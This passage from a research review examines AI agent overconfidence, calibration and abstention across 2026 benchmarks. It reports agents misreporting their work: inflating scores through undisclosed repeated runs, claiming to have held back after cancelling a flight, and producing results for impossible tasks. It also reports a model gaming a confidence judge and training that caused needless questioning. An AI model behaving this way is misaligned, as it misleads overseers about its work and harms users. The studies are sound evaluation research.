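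A modest fall in confidence could change many decisions because the models were averse to risk. The action threshold for these contracts is 50%, but Barkan and colleagues inferred each model's own threshold from its choices and found that all of them were higher. This caution offset some of the models' overconfidence, as it did for the timid managers Kahneman and Lovallo described.

The experiment fairly tests whether agents learn quickly, but eight earlier results are limited evidence. An agent with a true 80% chance of success on every contract would still fail at least four out of eight about one time in 18, so it shouldn't abandon its estimates after four failures. The self-correction argument also requires agents to learn only about as well as people do, and Barkan and colleagues had no human results to compare with the agents' results.

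### Judging finished work

An agent might judge its work better once it can see the result. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (February 2026) on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose tasks require changes to about four files on average. One agent did the work, and another built on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success. The second agent could read the code but couldn't run it.

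The table shows the average estimates at three points, with AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Actual success rate | Before the work | After the work | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Agents reviewing finished work were overconfident by 34 to 55 percentage points. Their Brier scores were 0.40 for GPT, 0.65 for Gemini and 0.36 for Claude. Always predicting each model's actual success rate would have produced better scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, respectively.

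Seeing the finished work didn't help the agents tell successes from failures. All three models had a slightly lower AUROC after the work than before it, though with only 100 tasks these differences could easily be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer. In one case, an agent initially estimated a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on a setting whose exact name would be hard to find. After reading the proposed fix, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the fix failed.

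The agents also estimated their chances of success during the work. Between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through, GPT's average estimate fell from 67% to 47%, Gemini's from 87% to 67% and Claude's from 58% to 17%. These drops were almost useless for predicting which tasks would succeed, because confidence fell by about as much on successes as on failures. Claude lost slightly more confidence on the successes. At some point its average estimate must have matched the true success rate of 27%, and judged by averages alone it would then have looked well calibrated. But its AUROC for the second half of the work was 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance.

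These results differ from those of Barkan and colleagues, who found that the Sonnet models they tested became more confident as they worked. This is possibly because those models rated their own progress, while here a separate agent read a record of the unfinished work.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs, rather than judge whether the work was correct, lowered its average estimates by 12 to 15 points. In one failed fix, an ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25%, because it noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new information.

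The change in prompt lowered GPT's confidence about equally on successes and failures, so the agent became more pessimistic but no better at telling them apart. Gemini's confidence fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. We would expect this pattern if the agents were finding real bugs, but neither difference was statistically significant. The closer review also cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

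### How easily developers can correct overconfidence

Kaddour and colleagues' results for GPT partly support the claim that overconfidence is very easy to fix. Platt scaling, a standard statistical method that fits a simple curve to past estimates and their outcomes, reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of GPT's reviews from 0.42 to 0.01. Having GPT look for bugs reduced it only to 0.30.

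The 0.01 figure probably makes the method look better than it is. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically be off by about 4 percentage points on 100 new tasks by chance, so a gap of 1 point suggests the curve was fitted to the same tasks used to test it. But the main point still holds, because the calculation is trivial for anyone who knows the outcomes.

Rescaling also leaves discrimination unchanged. With an AUROC of 0.58, most of GPT's rescaled estimates would have to be close to its overall success rate of 35%. Suppose it were offered 100 tasks, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. If it attempted them all, it would lose $30. After rescaling, it would decline nearly all of them and roughly break even. An agent with perfect discrimination would attempt only the 35 tasks it could do and make $35.

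A correction also has to work on tasks that the agent hasn't tried yet. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) gives some reason to think it can. Models estimated their chances of success on an easier and a harder set of tasks that involve typing commands into a computer terminal. GLM-5.2, the largest model in the comparison, was overconfident by 13 points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one. One small model was overconfident by 22 points on the easier set and 24 on the harder one, and another by 38 and 41. Subtracting each model's overconfidence on the easier set from its forecasts for the harder one would have left it overconfident by only 2 or 3 points. The two sets involve similar work, though, so a correction might not carry over as well to an unfamiliar kind of task.

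Training can improve discrimination as well. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it themselves or pass it to a stronger system. They first had each model try every training question five times. A mathematics question counted as solvable if any attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were. They then used reinforcement learning to reward each model for choosing to keep the questions it could solve and pass the others to the stronger system.

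The models' decisions about whether to attempt each question themselves were scored with macro F1, which gives equal weight to how well a model identifies questions it can solve and questions it can't. A perfect score is 1, and a model that attempts everything scores below 0.5. After training, Qwen3-4B's score on mathematics rose from 0.51 to 0.80, and it could still solve as many problems as before. Its self-assessment also improved on programming, which the training hadn't covered. Before training, it attempted all 722 programming problems itself. After training on science questions, it attempted 89% of them, and its score rose from 0.41 to 0.63.

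The training method greatly affected how much ability the models kept. When Yang and colleagues trained models to copy the correct decision directly, the models kept on average only about a third of their mathematical ability and a fifth of their scientific ability. Other kinds of imitation did less damage. Reinforcement learning did almost no damage, but it required many questions with checkable answers and five attempts at each.

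The results also show that larger models aren't automatically better at judging which questions they can solve. Before they were trained to do this, the Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters scored 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.51 on mathematics. These scores aren't perfectly comparable, because larger models solve more of the questions and so have fewer to identify as too hard.

Some evidence suggests that correcting a model's confidence reduces accuracy less in newer models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (September 2026) tested a method of getting better confidence estimates from models that judge whether a text is faithful to its source. The method improved calibration in nearly all the models. Older models became noticeably less accurate in their verdicts, but the leading models released since 2025 did not, and a few became more accurate.

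### Tests of newer models

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, October 2026) included models from the middle of 2026. Agents rebuilt computer programs from scratch, then estimated their scores without seeing the official tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 both overestimated their scores by an average of 20 percentage points, and their estimates were only weakly related to their actual scores on each program. In a later round, GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overestimated its scores, sometimes predicting more than 90% for work that scored below 50%.

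Claude Opus 5, by contrast, usually underrated its work by more than 10 points, probably because the work got better while the estimates stayed about the same. Opus 4.8 passed 65% of the tests on average, so its estimates must have averaged around 85%. Opus 5 passed 97%, and in two of its best runs it estimated 86%. But on one difficult program, PHP, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both estimated about 70% and actually scored 7% and 14.5%, respectively.

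The largest gap between forecasts and results comes from the hardest work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in August to list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis to which it assigned at least a 50% chance of success. The model worked on them until the start of September. After Khaitan and colleagues removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's forecasts implied that it would settle about 54 of these, but it settled 9.

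| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 53% | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62% | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72% | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 83% | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0% |

The model solved nine open conjectures, which is impressive, but its forecasts of its own success had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always forecasting 50%. The forecasts were better at ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given a chance of at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited computing time could therefore have used the forecasts to decide what to try first, even though the probabilities were far too high.

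How the problems were chosen probably explains part of the gap. The model picked the conjectures that looked most promising, which makes overestimates likely (the optimizer's curse). It also had to supply 100 problems with forecasts of at least 50%, whether or not it could find that many. The test shows what happens when an agent chooses its own projects, but it overstates how wrong the model would be about conjectures someone else picked.

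Models do better on questions with short answers. In *ConfidenceBench* (July 2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for the probability that each answer was right. Some questions could be answered only by someone who had been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same generation. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models tested, came last with 0.367, and five models did worse than someone would by guessing at random and always giving a 25% chance of being right.

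The volunteer answered fewer questions correctly than Gemini 3.1 Pro but scored almost the same, because the volunteer was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Gemini got 82.7% of the questions right, so it would have scored 0.143 by giving 82.7% as its confidence every time. Varying its confidence improved that score by 28%. The volunteer got 70.5% right, which would have produced a score of 0.208 by the same method, and improved on that by half.

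Some AI systems now forecast world events about as well as superforecasters, so the overconfidence in these agent tests seems to have more to do with how agents judge their own work than with how they handle probabilities.

### Overclaiming

An agent can overstate its results without being overconfident. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that the research group Epoch AI reported in October. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on specialised AI chips to invent a better way of training models. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. After adjustment for the extra time it took, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Fable achieved none.

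Both models implied more success than this in their write-ups. They had repeated almost identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better-looking score. Sol didn't mention the repeats, and Fable mentioned them only in passing. Both also presented their methods as more original than they were.

The models' records show that both recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores. Owen and Bye can't say how far the behaviour reflects deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. But if the models knew that the scores were inflated, correcting their estimates wouldn't have made the write-ups honest. In that case, their claims would look overconfident when compared with the results, but the models would actually have been misreporting what they believed.

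The problem persisted in more capable models. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had apparently learned about the human method in training, got the highest score by building on that method but did not disclose this.

### What would count as a trend

None of these studies follows a long series of models through the same agent tasks up to the end of 2026. Developers could publish such a record, but they rarely report calibration. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (November 2026) surveyed the technical reports for major models since GPT-4 and found that none compared the models' confidence with how often they were right. The GPT-4 report was the last to include calibration curves.

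Comparing the gap across studies doesn't reveal a trend either, because the gap depends heavily on how hard the tasks are. Suppose an agent always says it has an 80% chance of succeeding. If successive versions succeed on 40%, 60% and 80% of a fixed set of tasks, overconfidence falls from 40 points to 20 and then to 0. The last version looks perfectly calibrated, although it is no better at judging its chances than the first. A version that succeeded on 95% would look underconfident, much as Opus 5 did.

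Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found a real case of this in agents' estimates of how long their work would take. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 tended to guess about an hour and a half, whatever the program. Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average, so its average guess of 99 minutes looked accurate. GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes on average, so its average guess of 72 minutes was about four times the actual time. Opus 4.8's guesses were just as inaccurate on programs it finished quickly.

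Convincing evidence of a trend would therefore have to compare models at similar success rates, as the contract experiment did. It would also have to show discrimination improving along with calibration, because an agent can lower its average estimate without learning anything about particular tasks, as GPT did when it looked for bugs.

Discrimination scores can mislead too. According to *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026), a score pooled over many tasks and steps mixes the agent's ability to predict failure with task difficulty and how long the agent has been working. Suppose an agent lowers its confidence by one point after every step, whatever happens. If failed attempts usually last longer than successful ones, most of its low estimates will come from failures, and a pooled AUROC will make it look as if the agent predicted them. Comparing estimates at the same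 step, on tasks of similar difficulty, avoids this problem.

An agent might also know only which tasks are hard in general. Yang and colleagues tested this by having an unrelated model try the same programming problems. The trained models' decisions to attempt a problem were related to their own success rates even after controlling for the other model's success, with partial correlations between 0.22 and 0.32. When the researchers controlled for a model's own success instead, its decisions were almost unrelated to the other model's success, with correlations below 0.1. So the training had taught the models something about their own abilities.

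The tests also need to be larger. With 100 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues could only narrow the AUROC of the predictions GPT made before starting work to between 0.50, which is no better than chance, and 0.75, which is good enough to be useful. Halving the width of that range would take about 400 tasks.

By these standards, the best evidence for a trend is the improvement Barkan and colleagues found among Claude models. The models attempted the same set of more than a thousand tasks, and overconfidence fell while discrimination improved. Overconfidence could have fallen partly because the models solved more of the tasks, but that alone wouldn't explain the better discrimination. The researchers found no such trend among GPT or Llama models on the same test, so greater capability doesn't automatically improve self-knowledge.

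## Whether AI agents hold back or ask when they are uncertain

An agent that judges its chances of success well must still act on that judgement. In the contract experiment, models accepted fewer contracts as their confidence fell, which suggests that confidence affects behaviour. Researchers have since confirmed this by altering a model's confidence directly. But in tests that resemble real work, agents often notice a problem and carry on anyway.

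### Whether confidence controls what a model does

In a four-phase study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kumaran and colleagues examined the link between confidence and abstaining. They turned 1,000 factual questions into four-option multiple-choice questions.

1. The model had to choose an answer, and the researchers recorded its confidence.
2. The model saw the same questions with a fifth option, which was to abstain.
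3. The researchers raised or lowered the confidence signal inside a model and watched how often it abstained.
4. They told the model to abstain whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold, and varied that threshold from 0 to 100%.

When GPT-4o had to answer, it got 63.7% of the questions right. When it could abstain, it declined 56.6% of them, got 30.0% right and got 13.4% wrong. Its confidence when it had to answer predicted which questions it would later decline. A rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. This effect was about ten times as large as the effect of the question's difficulty, its subject, or how easily a search could find relevant material.

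GPT-4o was right on only 69% of the questions it chose to answer. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90, so if it had answered the same number of questions but chosen those with the highest confidence, it would have got roughly 90% right. This estimate assumes that confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread. Confidence was the best predictor the researchers found of which questions GPT-4o would answer, but it left most of the variation in those choices unexplained.

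In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues manipulated the confidence signal in Gemma 3 27B. Lowering it raised the model's abstention rate far above the usual 28.2%, and raising it brought the rate far below that. The manipulation could have changed how sure the model was, or how sure it needed to be before answering. They estimate that about 67% of the effect came from changes in confidence and 26% from changes in the rule for using it.

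That split may be less clear than it looks. The researchers found the direction to push in by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with questions where that preference was slight. The direction may therefore partly represent an inclination to abstain, as well as a belief about whether the answer is right.

In the fourth phase, GPT-4o abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but it followed the instruction loosely. A model that followed it exactly would abstain only when the threshold was above its own confidence. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it already abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%, and its abstention rate rose gradually around that point.

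Suppose the informed rebooking agent used GPT-4o's fitted rule with the traveller's threshold of 90%. It would wrongly decline about 63 of the 100 simple requests and wrongly attempt about 9 of the 100 awkward ones. Despite its perfectly calibrated estimates, it would score about −5 in total, compared with 50 for an agent that applied the threshold exactly and 0 for one that did nothing.

The other models also abstained more when they were less confident, but their abstention rates in the second phase ranged from 27% to 82%. A Llama model abstained on only 4% of the questions, so the researchers left it out of the analysis. Gemma largely failed to follow the threshold instruction that had worked for GPT-4o, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that most reliably got it to abstain. Sensitivity to wording may also explain why Moon's small models barely responded to the threshold.

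In all four models, stated confidence also helped predict abstention, even after the researchers accounted for answer probabilities, though it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Recalibrating only one of these signals might therefore leave the other influencing whether the model abstains.

These experiments are good evidence that low confidence can cause a language model to hold back. But the models are old by late-2026 standards, every question had a right answer among its options, and a wrong choice did no damage. An agent doing a task has to notice for itself that something is wrong, often partway through.

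### Recognising a problem and acting on it

*AgentAbstain*, published in July 2026, tests this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. Each pair has an ordinary task, which the agent should complete, and a copy with one change that should make the agent refuse or ask what to do. In one pair, a user wants a briefing on the approved 2024 draft of privacy legislation. In the altered task, the file is labelled 2024 but the official registry lists the approved version as 2025.

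An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0. One that decides at random scores at most 25%. The table shows results for some of the 17 models.

| Model | Acts when it should | Holds back when it should | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
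| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

For the three named models, multiplying the first two columns gives almost exactly the third, as we would expect if success on one half of a pair were unrelated to success on the other. Within each model, the correlation between the two was close to zero and usually slightly negative, averaging −0.10. Even for tasks it could complete, the median agent failed to hold back on 41% of the altered versions.

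Newer models weren't always better at holding back. Between generations, the Claude models improved at it by 13 percentage points and the Gemini models by 22, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at holding back. This fits the mixed results on calibration, which improved with capability in Claude models but not in GPT models.

Models passed an average of 67% of pairs when the altered task removed a tool they needed, but only 28% when two sources of evidence conflicted. A missing tool is hard to overlook, whereas an agent can follow one of two conflicting sources and ignore the other.

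Agents were also no more careful when their actions would change something. They correctly held back on 58.5% of tasks that involved actions such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 61.8% of tasks that only involved providing information. An agent that weighed its chance of success against the harm from failure would usually need more confidence to send an email or delete a file than to provide information.

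In the most troubling failures, the agent acted and then claimed to have held back. The paper's term for this is post-hoc abstention. For example, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which would have left a traveller without a seat. Post-hoc abstention occurred in 2.6% of the runs where agents should have held back, but in about 10% of GPT-5.1's runs on tasks that involved changing something.

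An agent can avoid this failure without better probabilities by checking everything it can before it does anything irreversible. But when the problem appeared only during the task, 74% of the agents that failed to hold back had already received a tool result that revealed it. The records don't always show whether these agents missed the problem or noticed it and went ahead.

Chen, Hayashi and colleagues at Salesforce (2026) separated those two possibilities in *Agentic Self-Awareness*. They altered tasks from existing benchmarks to make them impossible to complete properly. For example, they asked an agent to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. They then checked whether the agent identified the obstacle, avoided making up a result, formally abandoned the task and gave the right reason.

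On 64 blocked tasks involving typed computer commands, an agent built on GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 cases (84.4%) but met all the requirements in only 26 (40.6%). The agent could also fail by stopping in the wrong way or giving the wrong reason, so it didn't necessarily go ahead knowingly in every case it failed.

In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported a more serious gap, in which a model did not reliably avoid actions that it said would be harmful.

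Overconfidence could explain some of these failures, if an agent noticed an obstacle but overrated its chance of overcoming it. It can't easily explain why an agent would correctly conclude that a task is impossible and still produce a result.

### Getting agents to ask about unclear requests

A change that makes an agent more cautious may have improved its estimates or only raised the level of confidence it needs before acting. Suppose the rebooking agent starts asking about awkward requests more often. If it also asks about simple requests more often, it may just need more confidence than before. If it asks more often only about the awkward ones, it has become better at telling the two kinds apart. Neither result shows that its stated chances of success have become more accurate.

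A single confidence figure doesn't show why an agent is unsure. An agent asked to find a shirt may be unsure because hundreds of shirts match the description, which a more careful search could help with, or because the user never mentioned a size, which only the user can supply. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore had agents report two figures at every step: their confidence in the next action and, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the request left out something important. If the second figure reached 0.5, the agent had to ask for clarification.

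He tested the method with five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, and made half the requests vague by removing details. If an agent asked about a vague request, it received the full version and continued. He scored the agents with F1, which combines the share of questions that were needed with the share of vague requests that prompted a question. On the household tasks, average F1 with his method was 73% higher than for agents that reported one confidence figure, and 36% higher than for agents that also kept a record of their past confidence.

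These gains are large, but the agents started from a low level. With half the requests vague, an agent that asked about every request would have an F1 of 0.67. Matsnev's method averaged 0.68 on the household tasks and only 0.46 on the shopping tasks. His figures for each model imply that agents correctly decided whether to ask on 68% of household tasks and 49% of shopping tasks, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

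The cut-off also made a large difference on the vague household requests. GPT-5.1 asked about only 4% of them at a cut-off of 0.75, but 62% at 0.25, and 90% of its questions at the lower cut-off were still justified. So the model could often tell which requests were vague, but a badly chosen cut-off had hidden this ability. On the shopping tasks, lowering the cut-off helped GPT-5.1 very little.

GPT-5.1 remained overconfident in its actions under every method and on every benchmark, with an expected calibration error between 0.24 and 0.66. The method still led the agent to ask more often, because it gave the agent a separate way to report that a request was vague.

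Asking agents to report more also seems to have distracted them. Across all the benchmarks, average task success was 28.6% with one confidence figure, 27.8% when agents also kept a record of their past confidence, and 27.0% with the two separate figures. Matsnev found that agents in some failed attempts wrote at length about whether the request was clear, then gave little thought to what to do. The drop in average success is small, and each combination of model, method and benchmark had only 100 tasks, so some of it could be due to chance.

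Training can make agents ask too many questions. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training Beam, an open-weight model, on some tasks in which a simulated user withheld necessary information, so the model had to ask for it. Beam then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The developers reduced this by penalising needless follow-up questions and requests for clarification that took the place of an answer.

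Beam had learned to ask questions without learning when it needed to, like a model that imitates human demonstrators. It would have questioned both a traveller who had forgotten to give her dates and one who wanted a quick answer.

### Searching for a more cautious agent

Chen and colleagues tried to get agents to respond to the obstacles they recognise, without retraining the model. They changed the software around it, including its prompts and the rules for when to stop. They used automated searches that each proposed changes over eight rounds and kept the version that scored best. One search rewarded only correct handling of blocked tasks, while another also rewarded success on tasks the agent could complete.

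On the command-line tasks used in the search, rewarding only correct abstention raised the share of blocked tasks the agent handled properly from 45.3% to 93.8%. Because a search can find changes that suit only the tasks it uses, the researchers tested the customer-service agents on 32 new blocked tasks and 32 new feasible ones from online retail. They also separately asked the agents how likely each task was to be feasible.

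| Version of the retail agent | AUROC for feasibility | ECE for feasibility | Blocked tasks handled properly | Feasible tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 0.31 | 25.0% | 59.4% |
| Chosen for abstaining | 0.86 | 0.22 | 25.0% | 28.1% |
| Chosen for both | 0.83 | 0.24 | 31.3% | 59.4% |

The version chosen for abstaining was better calibrated than the original and much better at telling feasible tasks from blocked ones. But it handled no more of the new blocked tasks properly than the original did, and completed fewer than half as many feasible ones. The version chosen for both had almost the same quality of beliefs and matched the original's success rate.

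This search improved the agent's estimates, but the better estimates didn't lead to better decisions. The differences in what the agents completed are large enough to matter, although each agent attempted each task only once. The version chosen for both gained two blocked tasks, which could easily be luck.

Obstacles that appeared only after the agent had started work were the hardest. All three versions of the retail agent failed on all 11 new tasks of this kind, even under a more lenient standard that ignored the agent's reason for stopping. An agent that judges a request carefully at the start may not reconsider it after beginning the work.

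Asking an agent to reconsider can help, but it is not a dependable substitute for noticing the obstacle in the first place. In another experiment on the retail tasks, the researchers asked the agent chosen for both goals to think again, without hinting at the right answer. It corrected 58% of its wrong judgements about whether a task was feasible and abandoned only 2.5% of its right ones. On the command-line tasks, the same approach corrected none of the cases where the agent had failed to stop, and it caused some agents that had stopped to fail the stricter standard.

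The researchers also found a way to get a good score without changing the agent's judgement. In one version, the surrounding software detected obstacles and filed the notice abandoning the task. It filed notices on 53 of the 64 blocked tasks, and the agent wrote none of them. Such a safeguard could be valuable to a company that only wants to prevent bad actions, but it is not evidence that the agent can tell when to stop.

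### Rewarding a model for not answering

Reinforcement learning can also change a model's willingness to abstain. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a small model with 3 billion parameters on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. An unanswerable question might ask for the value of x² + y without giving any information about y.

For an answerable question, the model earned 1 point for the right answer, earned nothing for a wrong one and lost 1 point for replying "I don't know". For an unanswerable question, it earned 0.3 points for "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it correctly explained what was missing. It also earned a point for using the required format, but that point doesn't affect the choice between answering and abstaining.

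The penalty for needless abstention changes how sure the model must be that a question is answerable. Suppose it would answer 70% of answerable questions correctly and explain 80% of unanswerable ones correctly. If a is the chance that a question is answerable, then answering earns 0.7a on average, and abstaining earns

−a + (1 − a)(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8)

Answering is better than abstaining when a is above about 34%. If needless abstention earned 0 instead of −1, this threshold would rise to about 55%. Liang and colleagues trained versions with different penalties, so their results show the effect of moving the threshold.

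| Version | "I don't know" to unanswerable questions | "I don't know" to answerable questions | Answerable questions right | AUROC implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% | 0.38 |
| No penalty | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% | 0.82 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 63.9% | 22.8% | 57.1% | 0.78 |
| Penalty of 1 | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% | 0.82 |

The last column estimates how well the model distinguished the two kinds of question, again assuming normal distributions with the same spread. Before training, it answered "I don't know" more often to questions it could have answered than to questions nobody could. Training reversed this, so it did much more than move a threshold. But the versions with no penalty and with a penalty of 1 distinguished the questions about equally well, and differed almost entirely in how readily they abstained.

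Some of the improvement may have come from learning what the test required. When the researchers showed the untrained model five worked examples, including one unanswerable question, it abstained on 59.2% of the unanswerable questions and 23.2% of the answerable ones, which gives an AUROC of about 0.75 by the same calculation. The model could already recognise many unanswerable questions, but it seems to have needed to be shown that it could abstain.

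The trained model also improved less on an unfamiliar benchmark, where its abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1%. A version trained without any unanswerable questions got 67.5% of the answerable ones right, 10 percentage points more than the version that learned to abstain. Training a small model to abstain can therefore lower the number of questions it gets right, even if the answers it does give become more reliable.

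Reflection used a simpler reward for Beam on factual questions. A right answer earned 1, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, so the model should answer when its chance of being right is above 50%. To train an agent for the traveller's case, a developer would have to raise the reward for abstaining to 0.9.

The model rarely abstained at first, so reinforcement learning had too few abstentions to reinforce. Reflection therefore first trained the model on its own past answers, two-thirds of which were abstentions. Reinforcement learning then used questions that the model sometimes answered and sometimes abstained on, because it could learn from these.

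During training, Beam gave fewer wrong answers, while its accuracy stayed about the same on questions it had reliably answered correctly before. Reflection concludes that the training changes when the model answers, not what it knows. In this report's terms, the training mainly taught Beam to apply a confidence threshold to knowledge it already had. If it had only made Beam less willing to answer in general, accuracy on the familiar questions should have fallen too.

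Reinforcement learning also made Beam's abstentions more consistent across different levels of reasoning effort. Before the training, when Beam abstained at low effort, it gave a wrong answer at high effort 41% of the time. Afterwards, this figure was 12%. Longer reasoning had apparently led the model to answer questions when it didn't know the answer.

Reflection had earlier tried to teach finer distinctions by rewarding a confident right answer more than a hedged one, and a confident wrong answer least. An automated judge inferred confidence from the wording, and the model learned to exploit this. Reflection then moved to the three-level reward, which is harder to game but teaches the model only whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%.

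A fixed reward therefore suits only one ratio of loss to gain. He and colleagues point out that adapting a model to a different penalty for errors generally means retraining it or choosing another model. Their method trains a single model to follow a range of confidence targets. This matters for an agent that might answer a trivia question and then cancel a flight, because a model trained to act at 50% confidence would cancel the flight far too readily.

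*CalibraRL* (2026) targets calibration more directly. It trains models that look up answers in documents. The starting model had an ECE of 0.318 and was often more than 80% confident in its wrong answers. The training penalises the gap between the model's confidence and whether it was right, and adjusts the reward for abstaining according to how often the model can answer that question. A model trained this way could in principle serve users with different thresholds, if it used its confidence when deciding.

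### How often leading models guess

Many of these experiments used small or older models. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often the newest models guess on factual questions when they don't know the answer. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to answer correctly, including those it answers partially or not at all.

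Models differ widely in how often they guess. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon both guessed only 4% of the time at the settings where they did best. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 67. It must therefore have been wrong on about 12% of the questions, which means it guessed on about 57% of those it couldn't answer correctly. The firm's reports in October and November 2026 gave guessing rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

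A high rate doesn't necessarily mean many wrong answers. A model that answers 40% of questions correctly and guesses wrong on 20% of the rest is wrong on 12% of all questions, the same share as Fable 5.2. But Fable answers twice as many correctly, so users who lose as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one would prefer it.

The comparison changes when errors carry a larger penalty. In the traveller's case, where a failure loses 9, Fable would score about 79 − 9 × 12 = −29 per 100 questions. A model that knew 60% of the answers and guessed on 4% of the rest would be wrong on 1.6% of all questions and score about 46. Fable might do better if its instructions stated the penalty, since it could then decline the questions it was less sure about.

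The guessing rate doesn't measure calibration either. A model could estimate exactly how likely each of its answers was to be right and still have a rate of 100%, because it had learned that blank answers get no credit and so answered everything. Another model could have a rate close to 0 by declining nearly every question, even if it couldn't tell its right answers apart from its wrong ones. A low rate also doesn't require much ability, since LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, guessed on only 8% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

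Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy had risen modestly. If OpenAI had only made the same model more reluctant to answer, the model would probably have given fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones. The newer model therefore probably knew more or was better at telling what it knew.

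Claude Fable's rate may have fallen too. Artificial Analysis's accuracy and net score for Fable 5.1 imply a rate of about 73%, but on an older set of questions. The firm has since removed some of those questions because they had become too easy.

Among the leading models, knowledge doesn't determine how readily a model guesses. The wide gap in guessing between the Gemini models and their rivals more likely reflects what their developers rewarded. These results don't show whether the same models would be as restrained about cancelling a flight, because agents have to recognise doubtful actions as well as doubtful facts.
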